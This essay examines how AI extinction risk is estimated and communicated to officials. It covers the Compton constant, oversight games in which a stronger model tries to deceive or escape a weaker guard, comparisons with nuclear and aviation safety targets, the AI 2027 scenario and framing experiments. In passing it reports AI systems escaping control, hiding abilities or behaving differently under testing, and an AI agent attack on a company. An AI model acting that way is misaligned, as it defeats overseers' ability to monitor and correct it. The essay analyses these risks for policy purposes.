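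The name comes from a story about Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, and the fear that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal. In their version, Compton supported the Trinity test of July 1945 because he and his colleagues put the chance of disaster below 3 in 100,000. Other accounts of Compton's 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck give lower numbers. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, and Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives "slightly less" than one in three million. The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest.

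Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere. He told Horgan in their interview that Compton had never seen the calculations that he, Emil Konopinski and others had used to rule it out. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The story is therefore a good precedent for settling whether a dangerous test could cause a catastrophe before running it, but a poor one for accepting a small calculated probability of extinction.

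Engels and colleagues tried to take a first step towards calculating the constant. They had language models play four games in which one model, Houdini, tries to get past a usually weaker model, the Guard. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The other two are a debate in front of a judge and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer.

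The researchers measured how success in each game changed with a model's general ability, then used the results to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would be expected to win about one game in 11. If the final model were that far above the first Guard, the best chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10 percent in the programming game and 9.4 percent in the escape game.

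PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 percent chance of a threat from highly advanced AI. The failure rates in the programming and escape games are close to that figure, but they don't measure the Compton constant, because the researchers told the models to deceive and the AI in the escape game only described what it would do. Engels and colleagues write that researchers could estimate the real risk by applying the method to more realistic tests.

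Comparing a company's Compton constant with a yearly safety target also requires an estimate of how often the company takes the risk, because the chance of keeping control shrinks with every attempt. With a 3 percent risk once a year, the chance of having kept control falls to one-half after about 23 years, but with the same risk once a month, this takes less than two years. If the danger comes from a single transition, it makes more sense to compare the whole 3 percent with a limit for one event, such as Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, which is 10,000 times lower.

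### Expert opinion and fault analysis

Engineers check a reactor against its safety target using equipment tests and operating records. A 3 percent estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is one opinion among many, so dividing it by a nuclear target makes the result look more like engineering than it is.

Comparing AI with past events doesn't narrow the range of estimates much. In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected historical comparisons for AI that surpasses humans, including earlier inventions, defective products and the effect of humans on other species. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the comparisons. As a yearly risk, the lower figure is almost 50 times below the American core damage goal, and the higher one is nearly 40 times above it. He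 describes the exercise as rough and its results as only a starting point.

As with the aeroplane, a lack of records doesn't reduce the danger. It weakens any claim that AI is 41,000 times too dangerous, and gives more reason to ask developers for better evidence.

### When accidents are more common than calculated

Engineering calculations can be wrong too. Commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in major accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American goal of 1 in 10,000. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it may be fairer to count three accidents, or about 1 in 6,700. A rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce two accidents on average over that time, so three could easily be chance. But the record is hard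 to reconcile with the much lower rates that designers claim, unless new reactors are far safer than old ones.

Calculations often go wrong because failures that look independent have a common cause. The plant in the earlier example had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing all power each year. If a flood disables both generators in 1 percent of outside power failures, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,900. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators after an earthquake had cut off the outside supply. Engels and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their model of oversight, since a mistake in one check could affect the next.

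Engineers can also misjudge how serious a failure would be. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function responded to a faulty sensor. Boeing had not classed such a malfunction as catastrophic, so the function did not have to meet the limit of 1 in a billion.

Governments have kept nuclear power and aviation going even though accidents have sometimes been more frequent than calculated, so the risk societies live with may be higher than the official targets. Russell's multiple would be smaller if he used the accident record instead of the targets. But a developer's calculation that its AI system meets a limit could also be far too optimistic, and AI developers have much less experience of major accidents with which to correct it.

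### What people get in return

Regulators consider benefits, alternatives and personal choice as well as danger when they set safety targets. According to Koch, Russell himself says that people accept the risk of a meltdown because nuclear power has a clear benefit. One of the NRC's two general safety goals is that nuclear power be no more dangerous than other ways of generating electricity. The British regulator tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, partly because workers have some choice about taking the risk and benefit from the job.

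If AI brings far greater benefits than a power station, a higher limit may be reasonable. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is an argument of this kind. But the NRC compares nuclear power with its realistic alternatives, not with living without electricity. For AI, the alternatives include developing it more slowly or building only narrower systems. A developer who asks for a higher limit should therefore have to show what people would lose by choosing a safer alternative, not just list everything AI might achieve.

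### Proving safety first

The comparison with other industries can also be made without numbers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that AI should have to meet strict safety standards because comparable high-risk industries must (García Martínez, 2025). Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load, and drug companies must complete several phases of trials before they can sell a new medicine. She points out that an opponent must argue either that those standards are too strict or that AI is too different for them to apply.

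Requiring the company building a system to produce the evidence about its risk avoids the dispute over whether that risk is 0.38 percent or 10 percent. An official who thinks both figures are guesses can still support this requirement. Russell also says, in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, that AI should follow medicine, aviation and nuclear power in putting "the onus on the developer".

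No engineer can show that a bridge will never collapse, so the rules specify a load and a margin of safety. AI has no agreed equivalent, which makes it hard to say what would count as proof of safety. At the same conference in Singapore, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the evidence from current AI tests thin and warned that systems may behave differently when they are being tested. She wants developers to keep collecting evidence after release. Karan Bhatia of Google argued that the technology is moving too fast for traditional methods of governance.

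Russell wants developers to build AI systems that are safe by construction, so that their safety does not depend on testing. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compares making an existing system safe to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make its contents harmless. If nobody knows how to build the most capable systems to be safe by construction, a strict duty to prove safety would amount to a ban on them until somebody finds out. Russell told Whitworth that a safe path to superintelligence probably exists but is long and difficult, and that companies are not following it. Supporters of the rule should therefore be open about how much AI development it might stop.

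A licensing system could begin with something less strict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits and risks of each drug after the company has tested it, and sets no single limit on how many patients a medicine may harm. Russell told Gilman in 2026 that the White House had begun talking to the major AI companies about a system like the FDA's. Gilman also reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because the model could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A licensing system would require the company to provide its evidence before release.

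### Numerical limits for AI

Other proposals would give regulators or companies a number to use. In February 2026, Russell asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The limit for a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid could then be much looser than the limit for extinction. Regulators could also start with less extreme harms, for which there is more evidence.

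*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests limiting how much an AI system may add to a particular risk. The limit could be a maximum number of percentage points by which a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A regulator could apply such a limit to each new release. But because these risks are hard to estimate reliably, the paper recommends that companies use the limits to decide which AI capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities.

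Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. The commitments do not specify a probability, so each company can set its own level. Aviation regulators, by contrast, set safety targets that manufacturers must meet.

A numerical limit on extinction risk may be impossible to check. If a developer's safety analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, it cannot establish that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, whatever figure it produces. Regulators could reasonably set that limit as an aim, but in practice they would have to judge the quality of the evidence and decide how large a safety margin to require.

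## Conditional scenarios

A conditional scenario describes what would follow if a stated condition came true. Speakers use it to discuss an AI catastrophe without asking officials to accept an estimate of its probability, such as 3 percent. They ask an official to suppose that a company has lost control of a very capable AI system, and then ask what would happen next and what the official would wish the government had done beforehand.

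The probability of a scenario still matters even if the speaker never mentions it. A school can hold a fire drill without first estimating the chance of a fire, but somebody once judged fires likely enough to justify the time. In the same way, someone has to decide which AI scenarios deserve an afternoon of a minister's attention.

### A chain that multiplies to 3 percent

Suppose an official reaches the 3 percent in three steps. The official estimates a 60 percent chance that somebody builds AI far more capable than people. If somebody does, there is a 25 percent chance that people lose control of it. If they lose control, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies by 2100. Multiplying the three gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.03. The official has to estimate the second and third figures on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For simplicity, the example allows no other route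 to extinction.

| What happens by 2100 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds such AI | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
| Somebody builds it and people keep control | 0.6 × 0.75 | 45% |
| People lose control but humanity survives | 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 12% |
| People lose control and everyone dies | 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 3% |

A speaker who says "if we lose control, there is a one in five chance that everyone dies" gives only the last probability in the chain. The statement is consistent with the overall 3 percent estimate, but the listener hears a figure nearly seven times as large and never learns that losing control has only a 15 percent chance. A story that follows events all the way to extinction leaves out even more, because it depicts only the last row of the table. The other rows have a combined probability of 97 percent.

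The whole chain is more useful to an official than the 3 percent alone. Halving the probability of any link halves the total, and governments have different ways of acting on each. A treaty might affect whether anyone builds such AI, safety research might affect whether people can control it, and pandemic defences might affect whether people survive if they lose control. The official can also see how to revise the estimate as events unfold. Once such AI exists, the risk rises from 3 percent to 5 percent, and if people lose control of it, the risk rises to 20 percent.

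Conditions can also help people who disagree to plan together. If one official gives the first step a 10 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent, their estimates of the overall risk are 0.5 percent and 4.5 percent. Both expect a 5 percent risk once the AI exists, so they can agree on what to do at that point. This works only when they disagree just about whether the condition will come true. Someone who thinks people would easily keep control of such AI disagrees about a later step, and asking them to suppose that the AI exists won't change their mind.

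### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, was published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is pursuing its own goals. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can oversee.

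The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He told Lawfare that very few people think about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". He and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess and say they aim for "predictive accuracy" rather than recommendations. They reached the first ending by writing one period after another, then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. The endings split at a single decision, so an official can use them as conditional scenarios and compare what follows from each choice.

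Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Officials were not the main audience. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct first, explaining the ideas to a wide public second, and reaching specific powerful groups perhaps third. But in *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), published the same day as the scenario, the Center for AI Policy urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb it.

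Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026) and Vance himself. On 15 May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, his conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, in Douthat's interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance mentioned having read the paper by that earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

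The vice president's answer can count as a success for the scenario, because he discussed a pause without dismissing it. It can also count as a failure, because the story he had read was full of rivalry with China, and that rivalry was his reason for doubting that a pause would work. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi drew a similar lesson from a much less careful scenario at a House hearing on 25 June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). He played a clip from *The Matrix*, called the "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call, and warned that China must not be allowed to dominate advanced AI. A speaker who wants international restraint therefore can't rely on a frightening story to suggest it.

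Kokotajlo has since stated both the condition and its probability. On 30 September 2026, in evidence he reprints in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a Senate subcommittee that if the big companies automate AI research, they will have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. He also estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that they will automate it by the end of 2028. The senators could accept his warning even if they questioned that date.

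### Scenario sets and exercises

Government planners usually prepare several scenarios so that nobody mistakes one for the forecast. In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. It built them by varying five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario, anyone can download powerful but unpredictable models. In another, automation disrupts employment and provokes a public backlash. The others describe a "Wild West" of moderately capable tools that criminals exploit, a highly capable system that nobody can fully evaluate, and a future in which AI disappoints. The scenarios start from the technology of 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

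A planner can use a set of scenarios like this to test one policy against several futures without deciding which will happen. For example, licensing the few largest developers might help with a single system that nobody can evaluate, but it would do little about models that anyone can already download.

A set of scenarios can also distort probability. If an extinction scenario appears alongside four others with no indication of how likely each is, a reader may give it a 20 percent chance by default, the same figure as the last link of the chain.

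In a tabletop exercise, participants play ministers, company executives or foreign governments, and a moderator describes the consequences of each decision. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used such wargames to prepare their 2025 scenario. A game can reveal that two departments each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that neither has the power to do so. It can't measure how likely a catastrophe is, even if eight games out of ten end in disaster, because that result may only reflect the rules the moderator chose.

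### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a planned way if people observe a particular thing. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until safeguards prevent this. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted a general version of this idea.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a conditional approach to the automation of AI research. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in response to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" the most advanced AI. They would specify the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If companies crossed that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the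 riskiest research. The companies could put those resources into making further automation safer or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Fist and his co-authors aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they recommend preparing for it because otherwise the option won't be available. They therefore look for measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. One such measure is giving the government a better view of automated research inside the companies.

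Officials who agree on a response plan may still disagree about how much to spend preparing it, because that depends on how likely they think the condition is. If having the response ready is worth B when the condition comes true, and the condition has probability q, then preparing is worth up to q × B. An official who puts q at 10 percent should therefore have a spending limit one sixth that of an official who puts it at 60 percent.

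The trigger also has to come early enough. In the chain above, if the response waited until people had lost control, the risk of extinction would already be 20 percent and the response would be much less likely to work. An earlier trigger, such as a test result, will produce more false alarms and depends on the quality of the tests. Tabassi warned that systems may behave differently under testing, and a system that hid an ability would never set off the response. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold also has an incentive to argue that it hasn't reached that threshold, so somebody else needs to judge the result.

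### How detail raises perceived likelihood

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable, because the detail must be true along with everything else in the story. Yet people often judge the more detailed story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported this in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together (these are geometric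 means, which limit the influence of very high answers). The estimate for both events was more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

The effect was smaller when the cause came easily to mind without being mentioned. The forecasters gave a 0.22 percent chance to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36 percent chance to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A group of 245 Canadian students gave a 2.2 percent chance to a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and a 3.1 percent chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

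Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start by judging how likely the outcome is if the cause happens, which is easier than judging how likely both are. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that higher figure raises the estimate for both happening. Stories about AI can have the same effect. "An AI designs a virus that kills everyone" supplies a cause, so it may seem likelier than "AI causes human extinction", which covers that story and every other route. An official who dismissed a 0.5 percent route in a table might, after hearing it told well as a story, take it more seriously than the total risk of 3 percent.

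One possible defence of the forecasters is that the two groups saw different questions, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that the others had overlooked. If so, the shorter question produced an estimate that was too low, and the story partly corrected it. Advocates could argue that a scenario would do the same for officials who round AI risk down to zero because they can't imagine how it would happen.

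That defence can't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results, however. In one experiment, 147 students estimated what percentage of a group of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second, narrower category the higher figure. They could see both questions at once, so neither question gave them information they lacked when answering the other.

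The error rate fell to 25 percent when the researchers described a sample of 100 men and asked how many belonged in each category, and to 11 percent when participants also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A speaker could present the AI chain in the same way. Of 100 possible futures, somebody builds the AI in 60, people lose control in 15 of those 60, and everyone dies in 3 of those 15. The listener can then see that each group lies inside the one before. Like "3 in 100", these numbers still express a judgement, so the speaker should say whose it is.

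Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even when no chain of causes is described. In a study published in 1978 by the psychologist John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Asking a listener to "just suppose" that AI has escaped control may therefore affect the listener's estimate of how likely that is, even if the speaker doesn't intend it to.

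Scenarios still have legitimate uses. Tversky and Kahneman say they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but call them "highly misleading" as the main way to assess it. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the same experiment, advises readers to be wary of the word "and" and suggests that the forecasters should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. Dividing the estimate for the Polish scenario by four gives about 0.12 percent, just below the figure for the suspension alone. The factor comes from one example and isn't a general rule. A better precaution is to estimate the probability of the outcome by itself before reading the scenario.

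### Stories about the listener's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a risk feels closer when people write themselves into a story about it. Its software asks participants about their circumstances, writes an opening scene from the answers and suggests short continuations as they type. The two experiments, both in the United States, each had two comparison groups. One group read an expert-written story on the topic, and the other used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

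The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training grants. The comparison story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its comparison story came from a NATO workshop on the everyday effects of such an attack. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

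| Topic | Measure | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the issue feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | How close the issue feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Support for protection | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made satellites and science funding feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed policy views much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the funding experiment, participants who already knew more about the subject hardly changed their views. The satellite comparison is also the fairer test of personalisation, because both groups read or wrote about a harmful event,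 whereas in the funding experiment one story was about a delay and the other about a cure.

The researchers never asked participants how likely they thought the event was, so these results provide little evidence about how people judge the probability of a catastrophe. Someone can feel that a satellite attack would disrupt their life without thinking it any more probable. The researchers also measured the effects straight after the task, so the effects may have faded later. Neither topic was AI, and extinction themes ranked low in message tests about AI. An official who works on AI probably resembles the participants who already knew the subject, so a personal story might change their opinion less than these averages suggest.

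Details also gave people reasons to reject a scenario. Some participants said the 14-month wait made the problem real, while others found it absurdly long. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints concerned plausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became absorbed in their own predicament and stopped thinking about policy. An extinction story could have both problems, since it is harder to believe than a failed card payment and its main character may have no role in government.

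### When a detail turns out to be wrong

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, there is only a 12 percent chance that all of them are right. Critics can then use the mistake to argue against the general warning.

This happened to AI 2027 before 2027 began. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticized predictions of imminent superintelligence, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of its creators had pushed the date back. He called the scenario "a work of fiction". According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled.

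Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added to their website on 22 November 2025 that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the technology will more likely than not arrive after 2028. The scenario's title, which names a single year, was always likely to mislead people about this. The Center for AI Policy had told readers in its summary that the scenario showed a significant potential for catastrophe "in just two years".

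If forecasters move the arrival of very capable AI from 2027 to 2032, the rest of the three-step chain changes little. The chance that people lose control of the AI stays the same unless they use the extra years well. But a revised date is a fair reason to trust the forecasters' next date less, and an advocate who bases the case for urgency on a particular year can't then dismiss a change to that year as a minor detail. An if-then commitment avoids this problem because it takes effect when somebody observes the capability, whatever the year.

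Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The 2040 date is a target for governments rather than a forecast, so a critic would have to show that it is undesirable or unworkable.

### Naming the pathway

Leaving out the details avoids these problems but gives officials little to act on. A health minister who accepts the 3 percent estimate still doesn't know whether to stockpile vaccines, inspect laboratories or leave the matter to another department.

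Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

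The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

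To carry out any of these plans, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The plan fails if any one of these conditions is missing, so a government can watch for each of them and try to prevent it. That makes the list more practical than the 3 percent figure. The team produced no probability of its own and doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

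The analysis is a limited guide to AI risk because it covered three familiar dangers and can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of, which a superintelligence might be good at finding. It also considered only complete extinction, so a nuclear war that killed most of humanity would count as survivable, though any government would want to prevent it.

Unlike many advocates, Vermeer doesn't think governments should halt AI development and give up its benefits because of a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. An official can accept that a pathway is possible and still disagree with Kokotajlo about how fast companies should develop AI.

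Preparing for one pathway may also draw attention away from others. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A ministry that has rehearsed an engineered pandemic might be no better prepared for a power grid failure. This is a reason to start with precautions that don't depend on the scenario being right. Better pandemic surveillance, for example, would help whether a dangerous pathogen came from an AI system, a laboratory accident or an animal market.

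## Experiments on AI risk messages with the public

Most experiments on number formats, time spans and personal stories concerned other dangers, such as malaria, floods and satellite attacks. Fewer researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe. Some measured how dangerous people think AI is, others measured support for a policy, and a few measured willingness to act. A message can change one of these without changing the others, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the results.

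### What people already believe

Many members of the public already put the risk above 3 percent, a figure that advocates worry sounds like zero. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated a median of 15 percent and a mean of 26 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and about 13 percent of adults would say exactly zero. Quoting 3 percent might alarm people with very low estimates, but it would be lower than the estimates of at least half the public.

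But people may not mean much by these percentages. In the same survey, an estimated 68 percent of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. In an earlier survey that offered verbal answers, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66 percent of adults thought extinction "not at all likely". The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. Answers also vary with the time span. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 9 percent thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so within 50.

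### Before-and-after studies

The simplest way to test a message is to ask people for their views, show them the message and ask again. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of this kind from 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants saw a news article or video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI. Across all 500 people, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

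The group also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. After reading an article or watching a video, an average of 40 percent moved AI up their list or added it. The share ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on the article or video, but each survey had only 50 people, so some of that variation is probably chance.

These surveys had no control group that watched or read something unrelated. Someone who gives an estimate, watches a frightening video and then answers the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The surveys also ended after the second estimate, so they cannot show whether the higher estimates lasted.

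A Harvard study has the same weakness. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

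The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents gave the same answer both times. People chose from seven ranges, and the paper counts each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a few people moving from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range can shift the median from 50 to 70.

The talk had its largest effect on people who knew little about the subject.

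| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents only two people who changed their minds, so it is weak evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing. The audience was also unusual because its median before the talk was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. However, the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. These results provide little evidence of how an audience that starts at 1 percent would respond.

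### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, used a stronger design, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or to a control group. All three articles explained that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or people lost control of it. One focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

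The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of the fearful article's readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". Readers found the fearful article less credible, though, which partly offset its effect. An online experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also suggests that vivid stories raise concern, particularly if they present the risk through individual people.

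The results for policy were different. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. Support was higher in all three article groups than in the control group, and highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error for each comparison between two articles is about ±0.16 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest difference between articles.

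Her analysis suggests why the most frightening article did not win the most support. People who felt more fear were more likely to favour regulation, but so were people who thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article gave readers more reason to think it would. An official who accepts a 3 percent chance of extinction but believes no law could reduce it has little reason to vote for one, and none of the common framing devices addresses that doubt.

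Fear mattered more for support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article increased that support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Johanna also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The fearful and hopeful articles both increased these intentions, but the effects were relatively small.

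She advises caution about her results because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than emotion could explain a difference between the articles' effects. The links between feelings and policy views are weaker evidence than the comparisons between articles, because she could control which article people read but not how they felt. People already inclined to favour regulation may have found the articles more frightening.

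### Warnings and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious tested longer scripts on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script supported its case for worrying about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

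Before the August sessions, more details emerged about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

This is suggestive evidence for anyone who plans to quote an expert's percentage. A listener who distrusts Amodei's warning has no obvious reason to trust his 25 percent estimate, whereas people can judge for themselves from an incident that AI can behave in this way. An attack on one company is far less severe than extinction and is little evidence of how likely extinction is, but a listener who finds the attack frightening may still infer one from the other.

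The July and August results are also only loosely comparable. Engagious changed other parts of the script, for example replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. It didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores.

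In July, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to such measures than to "more regulation" in general. If these findings hold more widely, an advocate may not need to win an argument about a 3 percent chance of catastrophe before asking for support.

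Support for a broad principle is easier to get than support for a specific policy, and it means less. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed may not support any particular policy. Many who disagreed were not rejecting the risk itself. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason was that other priorities matter more, and that only 2.9 percent of responses mentioned science fiction.

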